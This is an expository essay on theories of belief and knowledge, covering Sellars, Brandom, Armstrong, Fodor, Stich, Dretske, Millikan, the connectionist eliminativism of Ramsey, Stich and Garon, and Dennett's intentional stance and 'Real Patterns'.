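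Brandom explains the parrot's failure differently. The parrot does not treat "red" as following from "scarlet", implying "coloured", or ruling out "green". We can draw conclusions from its squawk, so the squawk means something to us, but it means nothing to the parrot. On this view, meaning anything by a report requires drawing inferences, which is a weaker condition than recognising one's own reliability. Brandom contrasts a two-year-old who says "The house is on fire" with a five-year-old who says the same. People will ask the five-year-old how she knows and what they should do, because they presume that she can answer. She has made a claim and expressed a belief. But she may have no view about whether her reports of fires are reliable, and if so, by Sellars' standard she does not know that the house is on fire. Because the parrot neither draws inferences nor recognises its own reliability,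 its case cannot show which of the two knowledge requires.

### The regress and the space of reasons

In section 36, Sellars set out a regress that his recognition requirement seems to start. To know that a leaf is green, Nora must know that her reports of green things are reliable. She presumably learned this general fact from particular cases in which she called something green and it was green. To know about those cases, she must have observed them. But each observation was knowledge only if she already knew that her reports were reliable, which she must have learned from still earlier cases, and so on back to a time before she was born.

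Sellars replied that Nora must be able to cite the earlier cases now, but need not have known about them when they happened. When she said "green" in front of the grass at the age of two and her mother nodded, she had only a habit, not knowledge. Years later, when she has the concepts, she can remember that the grass was green and that she said so, and can count this as evidence that she is reliable. She does not need to have had any earlier knowledge, so the regress does not begin.

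This reply depends on memories that Nora is unlikely to have. People usually remember facts that they knew at the time, but here Nora comes to know about an occasion only in retrospect. That can happen, as when someone remembers a face from a party and realises years later that it was the mayor's. But hardly anyone remembers learning to use the word "green". Nora could more easily appeal to recent cases, or to her friends' agreement with her about colours.

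Her reasons are also circular. She trusts her reports because of the cases she remembers, and she takes these to be cases of green things partly because she trusts her reports. In section 38, Sellars accepted that observations and general knowledge depend on each other. He thought knowledge is rational because it corrects itself, since people can question any of their claims, though not all of them at once. This describes well how people find and correct mistakes, but it will not satisfy someone who wants a reason to trust our knowledge as a whole.

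Sellars could require so little of Nora's past because he thought that calling a state knowledge places it in the space of reasons rather than describing it. A surveyor can describe a strip of land completely without saying who owns it, and someone could likewise describe everything that happened in Nora's head when she looked at the leaf without saying that she knew it was green. In section 5, Sellars compared trying to analyse knowledge entirely in other terms with what moral philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of defining "good" by some natural property such as pleasantness.

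Suppose a neuroscientist finds a trace in Nora's brain that stores the time of the last train. This does not yet show that Nora knows when the train leaves, because the same trace might be there if she had guessed the time and then forgotten that it was a guess. Calling the state knowledge gives it a standing that depends on the reasons Nora can give for thinking the train leaves then.

A representationalist can accept all of this and still hold that Nora's belief is the stored item, while whether it is also knowledge depends on its place in the space of reasons. Sellars left room for this position in section 32, where he wrote that an assertion without authority may express conviction but does not express knowledge. A further argument is needed to show that a belief is itself a kind of standing, and Brandom later tried to supply one with his account of commitments and entitlements.

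Sellars did put one limit on what a belief could be. In section 29 he set out what he called psychological nominalism, the view that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair". If he was right, a creature without language cannot take a leaf to be green, and so can hardly believe that it is. This claim is not about whether the creature could justify its belief, and someone could reject it while accepting what he said about knowledge.

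### Armstrong's thermometer

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong used the thermometer as a model of knowledge in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right only by luck when the room is at 20 degrees. The laws of nature ensure that a good thermometer shows 20 degrees only if the room is at 20 degrees. Armstrong held that a true belief not inferred from anything is knowledge if it is related to the facts as a good thermometer's reading is to the temperature.

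Let a be Nora, c the leaf, and J the property of being green. Nora truly believes that c is J. Her belief is knowledge if there is some condition H such that

H(a), and it is a law of nature that, for any x and y, if H(x) and x believes that J(y), then J(y).

Condition H might be being awake, having normal eyesight and facing the thing in daylight. Under the law, anyone in this condition who believes that something is green is right. Nora must be in the condition, but she need not know that she is or that there is such a law. Armstrong's account therefore has no recognition requirement, and Sellars' regress does not arise for it.

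Armstrong compared the relation between a belief and a fact to the relation between a thermometer's reading and the temperature. He thought thermometers know nothing, because they have no beliefs. On his account, a dog can know that its owner is at the door if it believes she is there and would not believe it if she were not. The account makes it easy for infants and animals to know things, provided they can have beliefs.

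Armstrong's supporters will say that Sellars has described what it takes to know that one knows. Nora may know that the leaf is green without being able to show that she knows it, just as she may be healthy without being able to show it. Sellars' supporters will reply that a person who cannot tell whether her beliefs are reliable has no right to rely on them. In a well-known example from 1990, the American philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a surgeon secretly implanting a device in the head of a Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, but he has no idea why he thinks so and does not check. He meets Armstrong's condition because his beliefs match the temperature as reliably as a good thermometer's readings do, but Lehrer denied that he knows the temperature.

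Many people share Lehrer's reaction, perhaps because Truetemp is an adult who could and should ask himself where these exact figures come from. A dog that smells its owner through the door cannot ask where its belief came from, and we don't hold that against it. The example is therefore good evidence for Sellars' requirement when the believer can give reasons, but much weaker evidence when the believer is a dog. "Know" may have a demanding use for people who can give reasons for their beliefs and a less demanding one for other believers.

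### Moves into, within and out of language

Armstrong's account assumes that Nora has a belief about the colour of the leaf. Sellars also needed to explain how her words and thoughts come to be about colours. He had begun to do so before the London lectures, in "Some Reflections on Language Games", an essay from the early 1950s that he expanded in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, he distinguished three kinds of transition in the use of language. People enter language when they respond to what they perceive, move within it when they infer one thing from another, and leave it when they act on what they have resolved to do.

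Nora makes all three in a few seconds at dinner. She looks at the clock and says "It's a quarter past eleven", which is an entry. She concludes that her train leaves in twenty-five minutes, which is a move within language. She says "I'll get my coat" and gets it, which is an exit.

Sellars thought that many inferences depend on what the words mean and not merely on the form of the sentences. People infer "This is coloured" from "This is red", and "The street will be wet" from "It is raining". Sellars held that the inference about the street is good as it stands, though a logician might call it incomplete without the premise that rain makes streets wet. He also held that inferences like these, together with the "if it were" statements they support, largely determine what a word means.

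Sellars gave a matching account of statements about meaning. In section 31 of the lectures, he argued that someone who says "'Rot' means red" is telling English speakers that "rot" does in German what "red" does in English. The listeners must use their own command of "red" to work out what the word does. The sentence therefore only superficially resembles "Cowley adjoins Oxford", which describes a relation between two places. For the same reason, "'Und' means and" makes equally good sense, although there is no object called And for the German word to stand for.

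The parrot's squawk resembles an entry into language, but the parrot cannot infer anything from it. A thermostat has something like an entry and an exit, because it responds to cold by switching on the heating, but it makes no inferences in between. Brandom thinks such responses are not really moves in a language. He adds that inferences would be empty if they never connected with anything a speaker perceives. A child learning "green" must therefore practise both responding to green things and moving from "green" to "coloured" but not to "red". Brandom believes both are just trained habits at first. The child gradually learns many concepts together rather than one at a time.

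If inferences fix meaning, two people who draw different inferences from the same word seem to mean different things by it. A meteorologist, for example, infers much more from "It is raining" than Nora does. Sellars has to answer that their uses need only be similar in the relevant respects, as the uses of the German "rot" and the English "red" are. This is sensible, but it leaves open how similar the uses have to be. The same question will come up for any creature whose use of a word only partly matches ours.

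### The story of Jones

Sellars' account of meaning starts with words that people say out loud. But Nora can also think silently that she had better leave, and it is natural to suppose that her words get their meaning from the thoughts they express. In sections 48 to 59, Sellars used a piece of what he called "anthropological science fiction" to argue that one can believe in silent thoughts and still explain meaning by starting with speech.

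Sellars imagined ancestors of ours who speak a language that would have suited Ryle. They have words for public objects and their properties, and they can describe dispositions by saying what would happen under given conditions. They can also say what a word means and whether a statement is true, but they have no words for thoughts or sensations. Sometimes a man says "It's going to rain, so I'll take the umbrella", and takes it. At other times he takes it without speaking, and his behaviour is just as intelligent. His neighbours cannot explain how he can act intelligently without saying anything.

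Then a genius called Jones theorizes that something like speech goes on inside people whether or not they say anything, and that speech aloud is the end of a process that begins with this "inner speech". He adds that inner speech involves no hidden tongue and no sound. Scientists likewise model a gas on a swarm of small colliding bodies and explain how molecules differ from familiar bodies. Because Jones models thoughts on remarks, a thought, like a remark, can be about the rain and can be true or false.

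Jones teaches the theory to his neighbours. Tom watches Dick look at the sky and reach for his umbrella, and says, "Dick is thinking that it will rain." Dick can observe his own behaviour and draw the same conclusion about himself. Jones then trains him, applauding when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports this, and frowning when it does not. Eventually Dick can tell what he is thinking without observing his behaviour. He now has special access to his own thoughts that Tom lacks, but he applies the same concept to himself that Tom applies to him.

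People can thus come to use a concept that began in a theory to report what they observe. In Brandom's example, a physicist looks into a cloud chamber, where particles leave trails of vapour, and immediately reports a mu meson. If a colleague challenges her, she can cite the hooked shape of the trail as evidence, but this does not mean that she inferred the particle from the trail. Brandom concludes that theoretical things differ from observable ones only in how we come to know about them.

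In section 45, Sellars took up Ryle's charge that belief in inner episodes is a category mistake. He granted in section 52 that it would be a mistake to think of the inflammability of wood as a hidden burning that becomes visible when someone lights it. But air contains molecules in constant motion, even when it seems still. We have to find out in each case whether something is going on inside, and Jones has good evidence that it is. Descartes' followers must also give up part of their view, because on this account people are not simply born aware of their own thoughts. They learn to report them, and other people's evidence is part of what gives the reports their meaning.

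Sellars concluded in section 58 that people apply words such as "means" and "about" first to speech, and extend them to thoughts. He did not deny that thoughts cause speech. Molecules likewise explain the pressure of a gas, although people understood pressure long before they knew of molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sellars with the first explicit functionalist account of states that are about something, and Lewis' use of his myth shows how close their views are.

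The story of Jones describes one way people could have acquired the idea of a thought. This is enough to refute the claim that they could only have acquired it by looking inward, but it is not evidence that they did acquire it in Jones' way. The story also concerns thoughts that occur at a particular time. When Nora discusses a film at nine o'clock, she is not saying anything to herself about trains, though she still has her belief about the last train. Jones' theory is compatible with saying that this standing belief is a readiness to have the inner speech "The last train leaves at 11:40", and also with saying that it is a stored copy of that sentence.

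### Infants and animals

The most common complaint about Sellars' view is that it makes knowledge too hard to attain. A baby seems to know its mother's face, and a dog seems to know where its bowl is, but neither can justify anything.

Sellars denied babies and animals less than people tend to think. In sections 6 and 7, he accepted that they have sensations without any learning. A baby can be in pain, or have a sensation of a red triangle, although it cannot yet notice that something is red and triangular. Brandom distinguishes here between sentience, which is being awake and able to feel, and sapience, which involves concepts. This will not satisfy most people who object on behalf of dogs, because they think a dog knows where its bowl is as well as feeling hungry.

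Brandom also discusses when a child becomes a knower. He thinks it is up to the community to decide when she is good enough at giving reasons to be held responsible for what she says. He compares this with the age at which people can sign a mortgage. Some seventeen-year-olds understand what they would be signing better than some twenty-two-year-olds, but Brandom does not think the community makes a factual error by binding only the older ones. The comparison suits promises and contracts, which people create by agreeing to treat certain acts in certain ways. It is less convincing for a toddler who goes straight to the cupboard where her shoes are, because whether she knows where they are does not seem to depend on what anyone has decided about her.

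Sellars returned to animals near the end of his career. According to Brandhoff (2011), in *Wilfrid Sellars' Theorie mentaler Repräsentation*, the idea of a "representational system" entered Sellars's work in 1980, as part of a naturalistic explanation of how the mind relates to reality. Sellars applied it to animals in *Mental events* (1981). The philosopher James O'Shea reports that the paper distinguishes "Aristotelian" systems, which contain something that works like the words "not", "if", "all" and "some", from "Humean" systems, which lack this and work roughly by association.

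Sellars argues that an animal could represent something as being so without having grammar. He draws on Jumblese, an imaginary language without predicates. In O'Shea's version, the letter b names an object, and writing the letter in bold means that the object is blue. Italics mean that the object is red, and a capital letter means that it is triangular, so an italic capital A means that a is a red triangle. The letter identifies the object, and the style of the letter describes it. An animal's inner state could work the same way. One feature of a state in a dog's brain might stand for the dog's owner while another represents her as near, though the dog has no word for either.

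The dog that trots to the station can therefore have a Humean system. When it hears the train, long association leads it to represent its owner as about to appear. We would infer the same thing from the same evidence. But the dog has nothing that corresponds to "not" or "if", so it cannot consider that this might not be her train, or that if it is Sunday she will not be on it.

This is a considerable concession from Sellars, who had written that all awareness of facts is a linguistic affair. One way to reconcile the two views is to separate representing the world from making claims about it. Sellars had long held that some uses of language picture the world, meaning that they form a kind of map of their surroundings through natural relations that don't involve rules or reasons. In *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons*, Sachs interprets picturing in terms of feedback, in which a system acts, registers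 the result and adjusts. Sachs interprets the meaning of words in terms of coordination between several such systems. If that is right, a solitary animal could picture its surroundings without meaning anything by it.

The concession has led some philosophers to suspect that Sellars himself accepted a form of the Myth of the Given. If the dog's state represents its owner as near before the dog has any language, the dog seems to have the preconceptual awareness that he attacked in 1956. In *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, Akagi defends Sellars against a similar worry about extending his functionalism from meaning to cognition. In the dog's case, the defence is fairly simple. The Given was supposed to be evidence that could justify what people go on to say. The dog's map gets it to the right platform at the right time, but the dog does not use the map to justify anything.

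## Beliefs as sentences stored in the mind (1975–1990)

Jones, the genius in Sellars' story, taught his neighbours that something like speech goes on inside them. Jerry Fodor took this idea more literally than Sellars had. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that people think in an inner code with its own words and grammar. He thought that people are born with this code, which is distinct from English and any other language they learn. On his view, Nora believes that the last train leaves at 11:40 if a sentence of this code with that meaning is in her head and plays the role of a belief in her thinking.

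According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor originally argued that the only plausible psychological models at the time presupposed sentence-like representations. The argument was reasonable in 1975, but it would no longer hold once someone produced a plausible model without such representations.

Stephen Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, asked what it would take for sentences in the head to be beliefs. He imagined a tiny screen in his own head, covered with English sentences. If they were the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, they could hardly be his beliefs. The screen would have to show a sentence for each thing he believes, with a new one appearing when an elephant comes into view and vanishing when it leaves. The sentences would also have to help cause his conclusions and actions. If a surgeon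 could remove the screen without changing anything Stich thought or did, the sentences would only be a by-product of his beliefs.

Stich compared the inner sentences to a book recorded on a cassette tape, which contains sentences that nobody can see by looking at it. Similarly, the brain could store sentences without containing written letters. A type of chemical or electrical state might correspond to each word, and some relation between states might correspond to word order.

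### An inference in the belief box

Suppose that Nora's "belief box" contains two sentences, written here in English capitals:

- THE LAST TRAIN LEAVES AT 11:40.
- IF THE LAST TRAIN LEAVES AT 11:40, NORA CANNOT STAY UNTIL MIDNIGHT.

When her host proposes a midnight walk, a mechanism in Nora's head searches the box for any sentence of the form IF P, Q that is stored alongside the sentence P. It finds one by matching the words between IF and the comma to another sentence in the box. It then copies the words after the comma into the box as a new sentence: NORA CANNOT STAY UNTIL MIDNIGHT.

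The mechanism responds to the shapes of the symbols, much as a lock responds to the shape of a key, so it does not need to understand anything about trains. But a rule that leads from P and IF P, Q to Q never leads from truths to a falsehood, so Nora's conclusion will be true if both of her starting sentences are. This explains how a purely physical process could also be good reasoning, which was a large part of the theory's appeal for Fodor.

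Desires fit into the same scheme. In Stich's example, Sven wants to visit New Zealand and believes that he must get a visa, so he comes to want a visa. Similarly, if Nora has SLEEP AT HOME in her "desire box" and her belief box contains the information that she must catch the last train to sleep at home, a mechanism can add CATCH THE LAST TRAIN to her desires.

Stich also suggested testing whether a sentence on the screen helps produce a conclusion by covering that part of the screen and seeing whether the conclusion still appears. If Nora reaches her conclusion just as easily with the sentence about the 11:40 covered, that sentence was not what led her to it. A dispositionalist can describe everything Nora is ready to say and do without predicting how any such test would turn out.

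### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor later argued that thoughts must be built from reusable parts, because this explains the range of thoughts people can have. If an inner code has ten names and five verbs, and each sentence consists of a name, a verb and a name, the code can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 sentences. Adding one name raises the total to 11 × 5 × 11 = 605. A mind that stored every thought as a single unstructured item would need 105 new items to gain as many thoughts. If the code also has a word like "and", which joins any two sentences into a longer one, there is no limit to the number of sentences it can form. Philosophers call this feature of thought productivity.

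In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) defended the claim that thought is productive against the possible objection that no one ever has more than a finite number of thoughts. They replied that people understand harder sentences when they have more time, or a pencil and paper, which suggests that memory limits them rather than their grasp of the language. Their opponents were connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Two leading connectionists, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, had pointed out that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people have no trouble with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses.

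Because a connectionist might still refuse to talk about unlimited abilities, Fodor and Pylyshyn relied more on what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist who has learned English only by memorising a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. If the thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same three parts in a different order, that explains why the two abilities go together.

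Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape, so the same rule takes it from "C and D" to C. The second is a network in which one node stands for "A and B" and another stands for A, and activity in the first node causes activity in the second. The node for "A and B" has no part that means A, even if a diagram of the network labels it "A and B". The network's designer could leave out the connection from "C and D" to C, and the machine would then infer A from "A and B" but not C from "C and D", a kind of gap that minds don't seem to have.

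Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of animals without language. Otherwise, some animals could learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger. They were "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare. They allowed for exceptions where a particular shape matters to a species, as the outline of a predator might. If they are right, a dog can have a language of thought without having any words, and can therefore have beliefs in Fodor's sense.

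McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, reports that some critics tried to explain systematicity in another way, some denied that thought is systematic, and some said they didn't understand the claim. He thinks the claim is clear enough and that connectionists must explain systematicity. But if they build a network whose states have parts that recombine like words, Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that they have built a language of thought out of units and connections, much as one can build an ordinary computer out of them. If instead the network is systematic only because its trainers happened to give it the right examples, it doesn't explain why minds are systematic in general. Even a connectionist who accepts all this concedes only that thoughts have parts that recombine, and things other than sentences have such parts too.

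### How an inner state comes to mean something

Nora's inner sentences must mean something if they are to be beliefs about trains, although the mechanism that draws her inference does not need to use their meanings. Nora does not read the sentences and give them a meaning. Sellars explained the meaning of a word mainly by its role in inference. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan instead used the biological idea of a function to explain meaning.

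According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske holds that an organism represents that P if it contains a subsystem whose function is to enter a certain state only if P, and the subsystem is in that state. A simple example he uses is bacteria with internal magnets. The magnets guide them towards magnetic north, which in the northern hemisphere slopes downwards, away from surface water with enough oxygen to poison them. Ancestors with magnets presumably survived because the magnets led them to safety, so we can say that the magnet's function is to indicate where the safe water is, just as a heart's function is to pump blood.

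Functions make mistakes possible, because a thing with a function can fail to perform it. If someone holds a strong bar magnet above the bacterium, the magnet inside it will turn and the bacterium will swim up towards the poison. Its magnet has then failed to do what it is there to do. A stone that rolls into a pond has made no mistake, because it has no function to fail at.

It is less clear what the bacterium's magnet represents. If its function is only to line up with the surrounding magnetic field, then it still works correctly when a bar magnet turns it. Millikan answers this by looking at the mechanisms that use a state rather than those that produce it. Swimming where the magnet points helps the bacterium only if there is little oxygen in that direction, so the magnet represents the direction of low-oxygen water. She calls what a state is for its "proper function", which depends on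 the history of the organism or its ancestors. Two states with exactly the same causes and effects today could therefore have different proper functions because their histories differ.

This fits badly with Lewis' view that a state's typical causes and effects make it the belief it is. It also implies, oddly, that if an exact copy of Nora came into existence by accident this evening, the copy would have no beliefs about trains or anything else. It would reach for its coat at a quarter past eleven, but none of its inner states would have a history that gave them functions. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, could have beliefs on this account, but to find out whether he did, we would have to learn something about his past as well as his insides.

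Dretske denied that the bacteria have beliefs because they do not learn and their magnets do not work together with other inner states. A bacterium that repeatedly swims into poison will keep following its magnet. The dog that trots to the station, by contrast, learned to run at the sound of a train because, in its own life, the sound had gone with its owner's arrival. Dretske thought that in such cases what the inner state indicates helps to explain what the animal does. In the bacterium, natural selection wired the magnet to the swimming before that bacterium existed. The dog also has many such states that work together, so it may hear the train and stay where it is because it can smell its owner in the kitchen. On Dretske's account, the dog is a good candidate for having beliefs.

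### Maps and sentences

Dretske's account does not require representations to resemble sentences. David Lewis and others have suggested that beliefs may be more like maps. Maps are systematic, since anyone who can draw a river north of a mountain can draw a mountain north of a river. They are also productive, because a few kinds of symbol can be arranged in endlessly many ways. The arguments from productivity and systematicity therefore support the map view about as well as they support the sentence view.

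The two kinds of storage differ when someone changes her mind. Suppose a hiker believes that a mountain is 15 kilometres north of a river, that the coast is 50 kilometres north of the river, that the mountain is 35 kilometres from the coast, and that an oasis lies due east of the mountain. Then she learns that the mountain is 20 kilometres north of the river.

If she stores her beliefs as a map, she only has to move the mountain 5 kilometres up. The mountain is then 30 kilometres from the coast, and the oasis is slightly south of east from it. If she stores them as sentences, replacing "15" with "20" changes one sentence and leaves the rest as they were. Her sentences now imply that the coast is 55 kilometres from the river (20 + 35), although one of them still says 50. To correct this, she must draw inferences and revise her beliefs about the coast and the oasis separately.

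People do seem to make many such changes without effort, which is a reason to favour maps, but they also often fail to make them. Someone may hear that a shop has moved and still plan a route past its old address. This is easy to explain if beliefs are stored as sentences, but a single map cannot show the shop in two places, so a defender of maps has to suppose that people have several maps that may conflict. Representationalists who prefer sentences face a similar choice. Mandelbaum and Ballarini contrast the view that all of a person's beliefs form one connected web with the view that people store them in separate fragments, so that someone might correct a belief in one fragment and keep an outdated copy in another.

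Maps are also poorly suited to vague information. A sentence can state that there are some lakes east of the mountain, but someone who draws the lakes must usually draw a definite number. And it is hard to see how a map could show that there is no late train if it is Sunday. This may not matter for the dog, whose representations on Sellars' account contain nothing like "if". It matters more for Nora, who has beliefs of both kinds and may well store them differently.

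### Beliefs that nobody stored

Nora believes that there are fewer than 100 planets in the solar system, fewer than 101, and so on. Representationalists reply, as they do about her endless beliefs about when the last train leaves, that she stored only one belief, that there are eight planets, and can readily derive the rest. This divides her beliefs into those she has stored and those she could quickly work out from them. Mandelbaum and Ballarini give an example of the derived kind, the belief that Ronald McDonald was not the president of the United States. Most people have never considered this, but they would agree at once if asked.

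The word "quickly" is essential because the rules of chess settle whether White can always force a win, yet a person can store the rules without having a belief about the answer. A map also reduces the amount to store, because a picture of the solar system with eight planets already shows that there are fewer than 100 planets.

This reply implies that a belief Nora has not yet derived is not an item in her head and so cannot cause anything. The representationalist can say that the stored sentence about eight planets causes her to answer "yes" when someone asks whether there are fewer than 100. But then, before anyone asks, her belief that there are fewer than 100 consists in her readiness to infer it. The representationalist thus agrees with the dispositionalist about these beliefs, which vastly outnumber the stored ones. They still disagree about whether such readiness must depend on stored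 sentences.

Daniel Dennett raised a harder case in 1978. A chess program may nearly always bring its queen out early, and a user might say that it "thinks" it should. The program contains many explicit instructions and descriptions of positions, but no instruction to bring the queen out early, and one cannot quickly derive such an instruction from what it does contain. The tendency results from many features of the program working together. The belief that the user ascribes to the program is therefore neither stored nor derived from a stored sentence.

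A representationalist could say that the program does not have this belief. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a machine that works on symbols need not store the rules it follows. In Nora's case, the rule that led from P and IF P, Q to Q was built into the mechanism rather than stored as a third sentence in the box. If every rule had to be a stored sentence, the mechanism would need a further rule for using that sentence, and so on without end. Similarly, the program might bring its queen out early without believing that it should.

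But the same thing could happen in a person. A teacher might always put the hardest questions to the boys and be surprised when a girl answers one, although no sentence about boys being cleverer is stored in his mind. Many people would say he believes that boys are cleverer. If the representationalist agrees because the teacher's behaviour fits the pattern, then the pattern seems to be enough for belief and the stored sentence unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that representationalism then risks collapsing into dispositionalism or an interpretationist view like Dennett's.

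The representationalist's best answer, I think it fair to say on his behalf, is to ask what else the supposed belief can do.

Nora can combine her belief about the train with anything else she learns. The chess program tends to move its queen early, but it contains nothing that could serve as a premise, so it cannot combine this tendency with the information that its opponent is good at trapping queens. The teacher falls between these two cases, because he may reason from the idea that boys are cleverer without admitting it to himself.

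### Two small networks

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that connectionist networks might show that people have no beliefs at all. (This is William Ramsey, not Frank Ramsey.) They began with what they took to be the ordinary notion of belief, on which a belief is a separate state, has its own meaning, and can help cause other beliefs and actions. They called this "propositional modularity".

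In the first of their two main examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This makes sense to us, so we must think that people can lose beliefs one at a time. In the second, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau has long believed that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and according to common sense there is a fact about which he used.

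To show what a mind without separate beliefs might look like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network, called Network A, to judge whether sixteen sentences were true. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". The network had sixteen input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. The researchers coded each sentence as sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. Each hidden unit added up the weights of its connections from the inputs set to 1, added a fixed number called a bias, and passed on a value that depended on the total. The output unit treated the four hidden values in a similar way. The researchers used a standard training procedure to adjust the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false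 one.

The result is 68 weights and five biases, and no group of them is the network's record that dogs have fur. For example, the codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so the weights from the first two input units affect the answer to every question. Network A was also more than a lookup table, because it correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither sentence was in its training.

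Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a store of sentences, this would have added one item. Instead, the weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference encoded the new fact. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find no shared feature of their units and weights that makes this so. People ordinarily assume that everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in some way that matters for psychology. The researchers argued that this assumption is false if human memory works like these networks.

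Ramsey and colleagues concluded that there are no beliefs if human memory is a network of this kind, and if the network explains thinking itself rather than the machinery on which a system of sentences runs. They accepted that replacing a theory does not always mean rejecting the things it described. Astronomers still believed in planets after Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about them, but chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues thought that beliefs would be rejected as phlogiston was, though they admitted that such decisions are a judgment call.

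Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept the conditional and argue that, because people have beliefs, human memory is not a network of this kind. How people learn provides some evidence for this. Henry will remember where the keys are after being told once, whereas Network A needs retraining to take in a new fact. Ramsey and colleagues did not try to rebut this in detail, since they claimed only that certain conclusions would follow if such networks were accurate models of memory.

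Other critics suggested that a network's weights might hide separate records of its beliefs. They compared this to a computer that scatters a sentence across many memory addresses. Someone who inspected the memory might not be able to find the sentence, but the computer can delete it and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such hidden records would seriously undermine their argument, but said that the critics had given no reason to expect them. Researchers have since searched much larger networks for such records and tried to edit single facts in language models.

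Another suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives that sentence, which in Network A had the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. But this pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The critics could say instead that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. The disposition lasts, and this view is close to dispositionalism. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the disposition is still not separate enough from the others. The same weights underlie all of them, so one cannot say that the disposition concerning the hotel contributed to Clouseau's inference while the one concerning the train did not.

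That reply assumes that the ordinary notion of belief requires separate states, which Radu Bogdan denies. He regards everyday talk of beliefs as a practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, with no commitment about how their minds work. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan points out that quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary view of medium-sized objects, but this does not mean that there are no tables or chairs. Ramsey and colleagues would answer that their networks conflict with the ordinary notion of belief rather than merely failing to support it. Whether there is a conflict depends on what the examples of Henry and Clouseau show.

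A dispositionalist can easily explain the change in Henry, who used to be disposed to look for his keys in the refrigerator and no longer is. Clouseau's case is harder to explain. He would have reached the same conclusion if he had heard about only the train or only the hotel, so his dispositions do not reveal which belief he relied on. If there is always a fact about which belief a person relied on, beliefs must be separate enough for a person to use one without using another, and the representationalist explains them better. A dispositionalist can answer that sometimes there is no such fact. People with two good reasons for a conclusion often cannot say which one persuaded them, although this is only weak evidence that neither reason did so alone.

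## Ascribing beliefs from outside (1971–1991)

In "Intentional Systems" (1971) and later papers, Daniel Dennett argued that a system believes whatever an observer must ascribe to it in order to predict it well. He started from the position of the people around Inspector Clouseau, who cannot look inside his head but often know what he will do next. A representationalist would like to look inside, because Clouseau's behaviour does not show which of his two beliefs he relied on.

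### Three stances

Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess-playing computer. Its opponent could try to predict its next move in three ways. She could take the physical stance and calculate the move from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics, though this would take longer than a lifetime. She could take the design stance and work out what its program makes it do, assuming that nothing has broken. People take this stance towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or she could take the intentional stance, assume that the computer knows the rules and the position and wants to win, and predict that it will make the best move.

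Each step saves work but adds another way for the prediction to fail. A prediction from the design stance fails if a circuit has burnt out, and a prediction from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly. Dennett (1991) said in *Real Patterns* that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty.

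In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett described the method more fully. The observer credits the system with the beliefs it ought to have, given where it has been and what it could perceive, and with the desires it ought to have, given its needs. The observer then predicts that the system will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Nora has read the timetable, owns a watch and likes to sleep in her own bed, so the observer predicts that she will get up from the table at about a quarter past eleven. Dennett held that a believer is simply any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail.

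### What makes a pattern real

A being that could calculate the physics would not need the intentional stance, so Nora's beliefs may seem to exist only for observers who cannot do that calculation. Dennett answered by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. Knowing a chair's centre of gravity helps predict whether the chair will tip over on a slope, even though the centre is not a piece that could be cut out of the chair. Other points can be defined but are of no use to any science, such as Dennett's "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost.

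To explain what the useful cases have in common, Dennett printed six frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program filled each row with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to make five black bars, and changed some of the dots at random. Copying a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter method is to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

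How much shorter depends on the noise. If the noise p is the chance that any one dot is the wrong colour, information theory gives the average length of the most efficient list of exceptions as about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

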